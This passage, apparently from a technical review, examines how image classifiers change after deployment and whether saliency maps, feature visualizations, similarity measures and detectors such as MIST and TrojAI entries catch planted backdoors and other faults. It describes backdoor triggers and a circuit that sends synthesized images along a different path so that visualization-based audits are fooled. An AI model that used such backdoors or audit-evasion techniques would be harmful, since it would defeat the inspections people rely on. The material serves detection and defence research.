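Most of the changed answers were for images where the original network's top two probabilities were close. In a typical example, the original ResNet-50 gave "golden retriever" a probability of 14% and "cocker spaniel" 12%, and the 8-bit version gave "cocker spaniel" 16% and "golden retriever" 12%. With DeiT and LiteRT, 84% of the changes were in the tenth of images with the smallest gap between the top two probabilities. In MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, however, conversion also changed many confident answers.

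Rane also kept one type of operation at a time in full precision to see whether a single type caused the damage. For the ResNet-50, it helped most to keep the addition that merges a block's output with its input. This repaired 61% of the changed answers that Rane checked, but changing the calibration images repaired 41%. The errors seem to build up across the network rather than come from one faulty step.

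Pruning compresses a network by setting weights to zero or removing whole filters, often those with the smallest weights. A weight that matters for only a few training images tends to be small, because weight decay keeps shrinking it and few images counteract that. Pruning is therefore likely to do the most harm on rare kinds of image. Overall accuracy can hide this harm. ImageNet's usual test set has 50 images for each of its 1,000 classes, so a pruned network that failed on every image of one class would lose at most 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which accuracy hid differences between compression methods, including cases where answers changed but accuracy did not.

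### Recomputed averages and automatic adaptation

A network with batch normalization can also change while its weights stay the same, because its answers depend on stored averages. Recomputing these averages can repair a network (it cut the error by 3.5 points in Wu and Johnson's experiment), but the result depends on which images are used. For example, a classifier that watches animals at a zoo might have a filter that matches stripes, with a stored mean of 2 and a stored standard deviation of 1. A zebra produces a value of 5, which normalizes to (5 − 2)/1 = 3, strong evidence of stripes. If the network updates its averages as it runs and the camera spends a day on the zebra enclosure, the mean drifts to 5. The same zebra then normalizes to 0, and later layers receive no sign that it has more stripes than usual. At PyTorch's default setting, a few dozen batches are enough to cause this drift.

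Fine-tuning can change a classifier's features by accident. An engineer may freeze every weight except those in the last layer but leave the normalization layers in training mode. The filters stay the same, but the running averages in the normalization layers shift towards the new images, which changes the features that the last layer receives.

Some systems deliberately update the averages, and sometimes the weights, using the unlabelled images they receive after deployment. Because these images come without correct answers, a common approach is to adjust the network to be more confident in its predictions. If it gives a picture of a fox 60% for "dog" and 40% for "fox", the adjustment raises "dog" and reinforces the mistake. This approach works best when most of the network's answers are already right, and it can lower accuracy on the unfamiliar images that were the reason for adapting.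 After such updates, an accuracy score from before deployment no longer describes the network in use.

### The same weights on another machine

Even with fixed weights and fixed averages, the classifier's answer can depend on the machine that runs it. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the sum. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, but $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. Different chips and programs add the numbers in a layer in different orders, and the small differences can pass from layer to layer. These differences change the answer only if the top two scores are almost equal.

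Converting a network from one framework to another used to be riskier. *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (2019) describes a network that labelled an image "0" in TensorFlow and "8" after conversion to CNTK, and calls such conversions unreliable. *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* (2022) found minimal errors with ONNX Runtime but larger ones with Apple's Core ML. Some inconsistencies come from software faults. *Scalpel* (2025), a tool for testing the frameworks that run networks in cars, traced inconsistent results to mismatched implementations, precision errors and randomness.

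Rane's results are much more reassuring about current software, provided the numbers stay at full precision. All 34 strict 32-bit conversions gave the same answer as the original on every input. Changing the batch size, the number of processor threads or the software version made no difference, nor did moving from a CPU to a GPU. No answers changed across 7,854 images, so the true rate of changed answers for an image classifier is probably below 0.04%.

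However, the program TensorRT uses a faster, less exact number format unless the engineer turns it off, and this changed nine of MobileNetV3's answers. Rane also cites a study of seven classes of hardware (Shin, 2026), in which 8-bit networks gave identical answers only on machines that used the same low-level routines for whole-number arithmetic.

Someone who chooses the images can make these tiny differences matter far more often. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, ran medical classifiers on one graphics processor and split the same classifiers across two or four. For each image, they searched for a faint change, at most 0.03 per pixel value, that made the split classifier wrong but left the single-processor answer correct. The search succeeded for 21–43% of images with two image-only or image-and-caption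 classifiers, one of them a ResNet-18. In one example, a classifier labels an abdominal CT scan correctly on one processor but labels it a chest X-ray when split across two.

The search deliberately moves each image to the point where the top two scores are nearly equal, so those figures are not error rates for ordinary scans. But they show that a network approved on one machine may give different answers on another, even when the weights file is identical. Wang and colleagues reduced the disagreement by using higher precision for the few layers that amplified the differences most.

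## Can a person see the change by looking inside the network?

An engineer who suspects any of these changes can inspect the network's weights directly. But a ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, and hardly any of them can be interpreted alone, because the effect of each one depends on thousands of others.

Comparing the network's weights with those of a normal network doesn't help much. Reordering a layer's filters leaves every answer unchanged if the next layer's weights are reordered to match, and a layer with 64 filters has 64!, or about $10^{89}$, possible orders. Even two normal networks trained from different seeds therefore rarely match weight by weight. A fine-tuned network is easier to compare with its earlier version because the filters stay in the same order, but a list of changed weights still doesn't show which answers changed.

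Researchers therefore turn the numbers into pictures, of which there are two main families.

### Heat maps and synthesized images

A heat map starts from one photograph and colours each pixel according to its influence on the score of a chosen class. The simplest version uses the gradient of the class score $s_c$ with respect to each pixel, which gives the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Four common methods build on this:

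- Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values whenever it passes back through a max(0, x) step. The resulting maps are crisp.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images that run from a blank image $\bar{x}$ to the photograph $x$, then multiplies by the difference between the two: $(x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s_c(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$ for pixel $i$.
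- Grad-CAM adds up the activation maps of the last convolutional layer and gives most weight to the maps that affect the class score most. It highlights large regions rather than single pixels.
- Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

The second family consists of synthesized images, which researchers call feature visualizations. A program usually starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels, leaving the weights alone, until some part of the network responds as strongly as possible. A caricature is a variant that depends on a photograph. If $f_\ell(x)$ is the list of activations in layer $\ell$ for photograph $x$, the caricature is

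$$\arg\max_{x'} \; f_\ell(x') \cdot f_\ell(x)$$

A caricature exaggerates whatever a layer of the network responded to in a photograph. If the layer responded to fur and pointed ears, the caricature may be full of both.

### Heat maps of a network that knows nothing

A heat map can reveal a change in a network only if the map depends on the network's weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and comparing the maps before and after. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM gave nearly the same maps even after all the trained weights had been replaced. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects and involves no training.

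In the integrated gradients map, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative values changed completely almost at once. A person looking at the map could easily miss a change that a numerical comparison would detect.

A two-pixel classifier shows one reason for this. If the score is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, which depends only on the weights. Multiplying by the pixel values gives $(w_1 x_1, w_2 x_2)$, and if the second pixel is black (zero), its entry is zero whatever the weight. A handwritten digit on a black background therefore produces a digit-shaped map even in a random network. *Integrated gradients* includes such a multiplication. When *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left it out, randomizing the weights did change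 the maps.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks had to memorize their training images and could do no better than chance on new ones. The integrated-gradients maps for new digits still had a plausible shape.

Researchers still use the random-weights test on new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, uses it to check the heat maps of a new transformer design. But a method can pass the test and still miss real faults, few of which change a network as much as randomizing all its weights.

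### Twenty-four abnormal networks

Denain and Steinhardt set a harder test. They compared their 12 normal ResNet-50s with 24 abnormal ones of seven types:

- Three had trained on images with heavy random noise.
- Six had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes.
- One had trained on pictures with their textures replaced, which makes a network rely more on shape.
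- Six contained a backdoor.
- Four had a spurious cue: in 10%, 30%, 50% or all of the training images, the number of the correct class appeared in the bottom right corner.
- Three had seen no images of one class (backpack, academic gown or Welsh springer spaniel).
- One had trained on photographs with blurred faces. It lost less than a percentage point of overall accuracy but did much worse on harmonicas, which people often hold in front of their faces.

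Denain and Steinhardt call the first three types stark anomalies. Most of these networks are noticeably less accurate on ordinary images. For example, the network trained on altered textures scored 60.2%, against about 76% for a normal ResNet-50. The other types are subtle, and in most cases they reduce overall accuracy little or not at all.

For each network the experiment produced four kinds of heat map and a set of caricatures from seven layers. Let $z$ be the suspect network's picture for one photograph, and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ the pictures from the $n = 12$ normal networks for the same photograph. With $d$ the distance between two pictures, the anomaly score is

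$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}$$

The score is the suspect's average distance from the normal networks divided by their average distance from one another. If these distances are 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 1.5. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the score over 50 random photographs from ImageNet. A method detects a suspect network if the suspect's average score is higher than the average score of each of the 12 normal networks.

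The distance $d$ is a substitute for a human viewer. It compares the activations that the two pictures produce in another network, and it agrees well with people's judgments of similarity. A program can average it over 50 photographs and 12 references, which is more comparisons than a person would probably have the patience to make. But $d$ only measures the difference between two maps, whereas a person might notice that one of them highlights a suspicious number in the corner.

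The table gives the number of networks that each method detected.

| Anomaly | Networks | Guided backprop. | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Adversarial training | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Altered textures | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spurious cue | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
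| Missing class | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly every method detected nearly every stark anomaly. This is of limited use because most networks with these anomalies would also fail an ordinary accuracy test. No method detected a missing class or the blurred faces.

The results for backdoors and spurious cues are more encouraging than Denain and Steinhardt's conclusion that the methods struggle with subtle anomalies. Caricatures found all six backdoors and integrated gradients found all four spurious cues, even though none of the 50 photographs had a trigger or a class number added. An ordinary accuracy test on the same photographs would have missed the backdoors. An engineer who ran all five methods and investigated every alarm would have caught 20 of the 24 networks.

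That engineer would also get false alarms. A thirteenth normal network no different from the other 12 would still have at least a one-in-thirteen chance of getting the highest score on any one method. The results also depend on the distance measure. Guided backpropagation detected four of the six backdoors with the main measure, one with a second measure and five with a third. The two alternative measures also detected a missing class in three of 30 attempts, close to the two or three expected from false alarms alone.

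Denain and Steinhardt designed the test to be easy, so they regard a failure as strong evidence against a method and a success as weak evidence for it. The normal networks differed only in their random seed, which makes an unusual one stand out, and half of the backdoored networks had the trigger in 30–50% of their training images. A backdoor planted with only a few images might well not show up in the caricatures.

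### Were the 50 photographs to blame?

Another possible explanation for the failure on missing classes is that the sample of photographs was at fault, rather than the methods. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the chance that 50 random photographs include no backpack is $0.999^{50}$, or about 95%. If the network that never trained on backpacks processes everything else normally, as it may, its pictures for those 50 photographs should look normal too.

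A second test by Denain and Steinhardt partly answers this objection. For each subtle anomaly, they took 40 ordinary photographs and 40 that the anomaly affects, such as photographs of the missing class or with the trigger added. They measured how often a random affected photograph had a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary one. Guessing would give 50%, and with samples of this size, anything between 40% and 60% could be luck. The table gives the lowest and highest results for each type of anomaly.

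| Method | Backdoor | Spurious cue | Missing class | Blurred faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 100% | 69–80% | 43–69% | 87% |
| Integrated gradients | 94–99% | 42–85% | 46–61% | 85% |
| Grad-CAM | 95–99% | 53–55% | 58–81% | 76% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 96–100% | 51–70% | 40–74% | 79% |
| Caricatures, seven layers | 37–93% | 39–77% | 32–67% | 28–82% |

The choice of photographs mostly doesn't explain the low results for missing classes. Even with 40 pictures of the missing class, only two of the 33 results were above 70%, both for the Welsh springer spaniel. The choice of photographs does seem to have mattered for blurred faces. All four heat-map methods distinguished photographs of harmonicas with faces from ordinary ones fairly well, so they might have detected this network if the first test had used such photographs.

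The second test doesn't fully settle the question, because it compares photographs within one network. The first test compares whole networks, but nobody repeated it with photographs of the missing class. The second test also requires knowing which photographs to pick. In practice, an engineer would have to try all 1,000 classes, and it would be easier to count the correct answers in each class, since the network's accuracy on the missing class is zero.

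A heat map can look normal even when the network's answer is wrong, because Denain and Steinhardt always drew the map for the class that the network chose. A network trained without backpacks has to label one as something else, perhaps a mailbag, and may well use the same pixels to do so. The map shows where the evidence is, but not how the network interprets it. Caricatures may not help much more. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that dropping one class barely changes a network's features, because other classes need most of the same ones.

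Integrated gradients, a heat-map method, detected only one of the six backdoored networks, but it almost always picked out the affected pictures when the trigger was in the photograph. Caricatures detected all six networks, though in most layers they did little better than chance at picking out the affected pictures.

Guided backpropagation also detected four backdoored networks and identified the affected pictures perfectly, even though it had failed the random-weights test. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) describes that failure more precisely as insensitivity to the weights of the higher layers, so the method could still respond to changes in the early layers. Grad-CAM passed the random-weights test but detected only three backdoors and one spurious cue.

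### What synthesized images leave out

Synthesized images also give an incomplete description of what a network does, because they show the input that produces the strongest response but not how the network responds to other inputs.

Suppose a filter's response equals an image's stripiness, $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and fine-tuning changes the response to $t^{10}$. Both functions are lowest at 0 and highest at 1, so an image synthesized to maximize or minimize the response is the same before and after. But for a fairly stripy image with $t = 0.8$, the response falls from 0.80 to 0.11. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result. Knowing where a response is highest and lowest does not guarantee a correct prediction of even whether the response to a new image will be nearer the maximum or the minimum, unless one has strong additional knowledge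 about the network.

Geirhos and colleagues also checked whether a real network processes synthesized images the way it processes photographs. They synthesized an image for each class of Inception-V1, a standard convolutional network, and compared the network's activations for these images with its activations for real photographs. In the first two-thirds of the layers, activations for a synthesized cat resembled those for cat photographs about as little as activations for photographs of unrelated classes did. The similarity increased only in the last third.

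A dishonest supplier could exploit this difference. Geirhos and colleagues added a small circuit to Inception-V1 that recognizes synthesized images and sends them along a different path. As a result, a unit that responds to feathers in photographs produces a picture of something else. Doing this to the whole last layer lowered accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly identical pictures with no change in accuracy. They recommend using synthesized images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and not relying on these images to audit a network that someone else trained.

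This criticism applies less directly to Denain and Steinhardt's caricatures, because comparing a suspect network with 12 normal ones only requires the picture to change when the network does, even if it doesn't faithfully explain the network. A supplier who planted a backdoor could still try to disguise the caricatures.

Synthesized images also give people only modest help in predicting what a network responds to. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants chose which of two photographs would activate a part of the network more strongly. Synthesized images helped them do better than chance, but ordinary photographs that strongly activated the same part helped more. In a related experiment on what causes a strong activation, reported in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN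 Activations?* (2021), people were right 67% of the time with synthesized images and 60% with no images. Other kinds of picture helped about as much as synthesized ones, and experts showed the same pattern as lay people.

### Human inspectors

Two studies asked people to decide whether a classifier was fit for use. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the network's answers and heat maps, and rated whether they would recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

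Some of the networks had learned from mislabelled images, and others had lost the weights of their top layer. Participants rejected both kinds mainly because the networks gave wrong answers, and the heat maps had little influence on their decisions. In a separate test on a classifier of birds and dogs, heat maps for a training image looked much the same whether the network had learned it with the right label or the wrong one.

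Another network relied on the background. Most participants noticed that its heat maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Its median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the heat-map method, compared with 3 or 4 for a normal network, so people had doubts but did not firmly reject it. Adebayo and colleagues note that dogs are familiar animals and that people might rely more on heat maps in a field they do not know. However, the clue these participants used most was wrong answers, and a network with a subtle anomaly gives very few of those on ordinary photographs.

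The second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), examined spurious cues that the inspector does not know about. The researchers trained networks to associate one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as dependent on the cue if adding it to images of other classes switched more than 85% of its answers to the associated class.

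They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate such networks on the same scale. Only some were warned about possible spurious cues. Each person saw either no explanation or one of three kinds. SmoothGrad is a heat map averaged over noisy copies of the image. TCAV measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept, such as stripes, that the user specifies with example pictures. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced an answer. The table gives the median rating for the networks that relied on a cue.

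| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people slightly more cautious, but only TCAV combined with a warning led them to reject the network. The user has to give TCAV a concept in advance, so it can confirm a suspicion but is unlikely to reveal a problem the user doesn't already suspect. Heat maps also raised false alarms, because they often highlighted a tag in the image even for a normal network that didn't use it.

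Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of these methods reliably reveals an unknown cue. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this after comparing explanations from networks with and without a spurious cue. It finds that some types of explanation may be effective even when the cue is unknown. Denain and Steinhardt's result for integrated gradients supports this view, since the method detected all four networks that had a spurious cue, even when tested on photographs without the added number.

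The two positions are compatible if the important difference is whether there are normal networks to compare against. A person who looks at one heat map can't know how much it would vary between normal networks, while Denain and Steinhardt's program had 12 normal networks to measure this. Their result is good evidence that the maps contain the information, but it doesn't show that a person could extract it by eye.

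### Comparing two networks by their concepts

More recent work compares two networks directly and presents the differences in a form that people can read. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) introduce a method called RSVC. It has four steps:

1. Cut photographs of one class into patches and record each network's activations for every patch.
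2. Break down the first network's activations into ten recurring patterns, called concepts. The patches in which a pattern is strongest show a person what it represents, such as a blue jay's tail.
3. Try to predict the strength of each concept in each patch from the second network's activations.
4. Calculate the correlation between predicted and actual strength. A value near 1 means that the second network has the concept too, and a value near 0 means that it does not.

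The prediction in step 3 can combine the second network's units in any order, so differences in the order of filters no longer matter.

To test RSVC, the researchers trained two ResNet-18s on photographs of birds with pink squares added. For the first, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of one species, the common eider, and on no others. For the second, it appeared on half the pictures of every species, so it didn't help identify any of them. Both networks scored about 34% on the test set. RSVC found a pink-square concept in the first network that the second could not predict, with a correlation near zero, while two other concepts for the same species matched well. A person could therefore see a difference between the networks that their test scores did not reveal. However, the square was present in the test pictures of eiders, and it appeared in many more images than the one to three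 odd ones that can be enough to create an association.

Missing classes were again much harder to see. The researchers trained another network without any of the 169 waterbird classes, then froze its features and retrained only the last layer on all the birds. Accuracy fell from 34% to 25%, but RSVC found only slightly more dissimilar concepts than it did between two ordinary networks trained from different seeds. This fits Denain and Steinhardt's suggestion that classes share most of their features. A single missing class would probably not be visible at all, since removing 169 made so little difference.

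The same three researchers developed a second method, RDX, for cases where the differences are small. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) found that older concept methods often produce indistinguishable pictures for two similar networks, because these methods display the images that best fit each concept, and those images are nearly the same for both networks. RDX instead looks for images that one network treats as similar and the other does not.

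For each image, RDX ranks all the other images from nearest to farthest according to each network's activations. Let $D_A^{ij}$ be the rank of image $j$ as seen from image $i$ in network $A$, and $D_B^{ij}$ the same for network $B$. The difference between them is

$$G^{ij} = \tanh\!\left(\gamma\,\frac{D_A^{ij} - D_B^{ij}}{\min(D_A^{ij}, D_B^{ij})}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant. Dividing by the smaller rank gives more weight to changes among close neighbours. If an image is the nearest neighbour in $A$ and number 101 in $B$, the fraction is −100. If it moves from 500 to 600, the fraction is only −0.2. RDX then groups images that are close together in $A$ but not in $B$ and displays a few from each group.

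One test compared a bird classifier that describes each photograph by 112 concepts with a version missing one of them, "spotted wing". RDX displayed groups in which the reduced version mixed spotted and unspotted wings. An older method gave nearly the same pictures for both versions, and none of them related to spots. RDX also recovered a difference between two versions of a small digit classifier, one from early in training with 94% accuracy and one from late in training with 98%.

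The researchers also used RDX to compare CLIP with a version fine-tuned on iNaturalist. It showed that only the fine-tuned network clearly separated two maple species with autumn-coloured leaves. This is a gain from fine-tuning, but the method works in both directions, so it could in principle show a loss.

The tests of RDX used up to 5,000 images, and for the large networks these came from a few easily confused classes. Someone looking for an unknown change would therefore have to know where to look or repeat the comparison many times. Only some of the differences RDX found between the maple groups corresponded to differences in the networks' answers. RDX also produces a fixed number of image groups for any pair of networks, so an engineer would first need to compare several normal pairs to know which differences are unusual.

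*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes another method, which labels a network's units by concept and has been used to compare ResNet-50s trained with different recipes. None of these three studies tested its method on a classifier that was backdoored, trained with blurred faces, or missing a single class. The closest tests were the pink square and the deleted wing concept, and in both cases the researchers knew what they had changed.

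Research on language models has gone further in studying subtle changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that earlier concept-comparison methods are not sensitive enough to detect the small internal shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) tests a method that subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and searches for concepts in the difference. The subtraction makes sense because fine-tuning keeps a model's units in the same order. The method could therefore be tried on an image classifier before and after fine-tuning, but it would not work directly on two classifiers trained from different seeds.

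## Can automated comparison of a network's internals detect the change?

A program can compare two networks directly from their weights and activations, without pictures, and flag a difference that looks too large. Several such programs detect planted faults without scoring any of the networks' answers, and they are the strongest evidence against the claim that only testing works.

### One number for how alike two networks are

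Two networks may use similar filters in a different order, so measures of representational similarity compare how each network relates images to one another. If each network produces similar activations for two photographs of cats and very different ones for a lorry, the networks relate the three pictures in the same way, even if different filters produce those activations.

The best-known measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $x_i$ be the list of activations that a layer of the first network produces for image $i$, minus the average over all images, and let $K_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j$. Let $L_{ij}$ be the same quantity for the second network. Then

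$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

A value of 1 means the two tables of relations are proportional, and a value near 0 means they have almost nothing in common. Reordering the filters leaves every $K_{ij}$ unchanged.

A high CKA does not guarantee similar behaviour. Suppose a layer's activations vary along three independent directions with variances 10, 3 and 1, and only the third direction distinguishes harmonicas from other objects. If fine-tuning wipes out that direction, the CKA between the old layer and the new one is

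$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2 + 3^2}{10^2 + 3^2 + 1^2}} \approx 0.995$$

CKA has barely changed, even though the network can no longer recognize harmonicas. CKA depends on the squares of the variances, so it mostly reflects the few directions in which activations vary most.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested such measures in 2021. They argued that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. They tried deleting directions of variation and changing the random seed, in language models as well as image classifiers. The popular measures had different weaknesses, and CKA was insensitive to deletions that did real damage. An older and simpler measure, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and records the remaining distance, did surprisingly well overall, though in some settings every measure failed. In 2023,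 Davari and colleagues showed the opposite problem by changing CKA considerably while keeping a network's behaviour nearly the same.

Even with a better measure, an engineer would need to know how much networks differ when nothing has gone wrong to judge whether a similarity of 0.95 is normal.

### Learning what a normal update looks like

Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, build that knowledge into their method, MIST. It is meant for a company that trusts its current classifier but not all of the images it will use to fine-tune it. MIST first simulates normal updates:

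1. Split the trusted training images into two halves. Train a network from scratch on one half and fine-tune it on the other.
2. Run the network from before and after the fine-tuning on a clean test set, and group the images by the class each version assigns to them.
3. For each class, collect the pre-activations in the last convolutional layer (the filters' outputs before the max(0, x) step), scale them to lie between −1 and 1, and make a histogram.
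4. Measure the distance between the "before" and "after" histograms for each class.
5. Repeat all this 15 times with different splits.

If a histogram with three bars changes from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%, the distance is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.14$. The histogram doesn't record which filter produced which value, so the order of the filters doesn't matter either.

For a classifier with ten classes, each simulated update gives ten distances. MIST computes their averages $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each distance varies and which ones tend to rise together. It then measures the ten distances $x$ for the real update and calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance:

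$$D^2 = (x - \mu)^{T}\, \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)$$

Unlike an ordinary distance, this one accounts for which changes usually occur together. Suppose a classifier has two classes, cat and dog, and normal updates move both histograms by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.9. An update that moves both by 0.14 gives $D^2 \approx 4$. One that moves cat by 0.14 and dog by only 0.06 gives $D^2 = 80$, although each value is again two standard deviations from its average.

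MIST raises an alarm if $D^2$ exceeds a threshold that only one normal update in a thousand should exceed, provided normal distances follow a bell curve. The threshold is about 13.8 for two classes and 29.6 for ten. The one-in-a-thousand figure is rough in practice. For a traffic-sign collection with 43 classes, for example, MIST has to estimate the 946 separate entries of $\Sigma$ from 15 updates. It uses a standard correction that pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix.

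### How often MIST is right

Pasini and colleagues tested MIST on an 18-layer ResNet, a convolutional network. They used four image datasets and eight ways of planting a backdoor, from a visible patch to a slight warping of the whole picture. For each dataset they made ten backdoored networks per attack and ten clean ones. They then repeated the experiment with one extra round of clean fine-tuning before the update under test.

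| Images | Backdoors detected, first update | False alarms, first update | Backdoors detected, after extra round | False alarms, after extra round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 76 of 80 | 1 of 10 |
| House numbers | 72 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 77 of 80 | 2 of 10 |
| Traffic signs | 80 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 10 |
| Faces | 57 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 64 of 80 | 1 of 10 |

The paper weights clean and backdoored networks equally, and MIST's average detection accuracy is 0.95 for the first update and 0.89 after the extra round. MIST succeeded by checking the networks' internals using only clean images. Testing the networks' accuracy on the same images would have missed the backdoors. The hardest attack to detect added faint stripes to the picture, and MIST caught it in 30 of 40 networks on the first update.

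The fall from 0.95 to 0.89 came entirely from false alarms. After the extra round, MIST detected slightly more backdoors (297 of 320, up from 286), but it also flagged 6 of the 40 clean networks, or 15%, when the threshold should allow 0.1%. A single harmless round of fine-tuning evidently made the simulated updates a poor guide to normal ones.

This matters a great deal if backdoors are rare. If one update in a hundred contained a backdoor, a hundred updates would produce about 16 alarms at these rates, and 15 of them would be false. Pasini and colleagues suggest recomputing the reference distribution from newer clean data, which should help but requires training another 15 networks and fine-tuning each of them. They did not test longer series of updates.

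MIST did much better than three existing detectors, the best of which had an average accuracy of 0.75. The comparison favors MIST, though, because the other three work without a trusted earlier version of the network.

It is less clear how MIST would handle the accidental changes that most engineers face. Its simulated updates all use more images of the same kind, so harmless fine-tuning on sketches might well set off an alarm. Pasini and colleagues tested only planted backdoors, not missing classes or faulty hardware. They do cite earlier work in which similar histograms helped to sort faulty networks by type of fault, which gives some reason for optimism.

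### Recording trouble during training

MIST compares a network before and after an update. *PaTAS* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) instead records how well the training data supported each weight, using a score called trust.

The idea is that a weight should need only small corrections once training has settled. If large corrections keep coming, the training images probably disagree about what the weight should be, and wrong labels are one possible cause. For each neuron, PaTAS counts the incoming weights with a gradient below a threshold (call this number $r$) and those with a larger one ($s$). It turns the counts into three shares that add up to one:

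$$\text{trust} = \frac{r}{r+s+2} \qquad \text{distrust} = \frac{s}{r+s+2} \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

PaTAS gives a trust of 0.89 to a neuron with 784 incoming weights, 700 of which have small gradients. It updates the trust in every weight after each batch, using anything the engineer knows about how reliable the labels are. Afterwards it passes these values through the network layer by layer to calculate the trust in an answer.

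To test whether this reveals bad labels, Ouattara and colleagues changed some of the training labels in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and then trained a network on it. They gave PaTAS no information about which labels were wrong.

| Labels changed | Test accuracy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.9% | 0.998 |
| 10% | 94.7% | 0.682 |
| 30% | 93.7% | 0.682 |
| 50% | 82.8% | 0.681 |

Trust fell by 31.7% when 10% of labels were wrong, the lowest rate tested, and stayed at about that level at higher rates. The program trains on batches of 128 images, and at the 10% rate, the chance that a batch has no wrong labels is about one in 700,000. Practically every batch therefore causes large corrections, and more wrong labels make no further difference. If only one label in a thousand were wrong, 88% of batches would have no errors. Ouattara and colleagues did not test rates below 10%, so the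 method might miss the small anomalies that are hardest to find by other means.

The 3.2-point drop in accuracy amounts to 320 of MNIST's 10,000 test images, far more than normal runs differ by, so comparing the network with one normal network on a clean test set would have revealed the problem. PaTAS is more useful when nobody has a clean test set, for instance because the same people labelled all the images. But a simpler check in the same paper also needs no test images. It counts the training labels that differ from the finished network's confident predictions, and it gave 9.9%, 28.8% and 46.1% for true mislabelling rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. It only works if someone has kept the training data.

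The network in this experiment was fully connected. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, noisy labels lowered trust from 0.697 to 0.521, a drop of 25%. The clean convolutional network scored about the same as the corrupted MNIST network, so a trust score means little without a healthy network of the same design for comparison. The score also depends on the settings. With a very low gradient threshold, a network trained on clean digits scored only 0.573.

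PaTAS also needs the gradients from training, so it cannot be used to evaluate a finished network from an outside supplier. Running it during training cut the speed from about 2,200 steps per second to 7, although it can instead run later on a stored record of the training.

### Detectors that learn from faulty networks

A buyer who has only the finished weights can still compare them with those of known good and bad networks. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, announced its TrojAI programme in 2019 and spent several years on this problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In each round, research teams received example networks, some of them with backdoors, and submitted detectors. The organizers ran the detectors on networks the teams had not seen. They scored each detector mainly by AUC, which here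 is the probability that it gives a higher suspicion score to a random backdoored network than to a random clean one.

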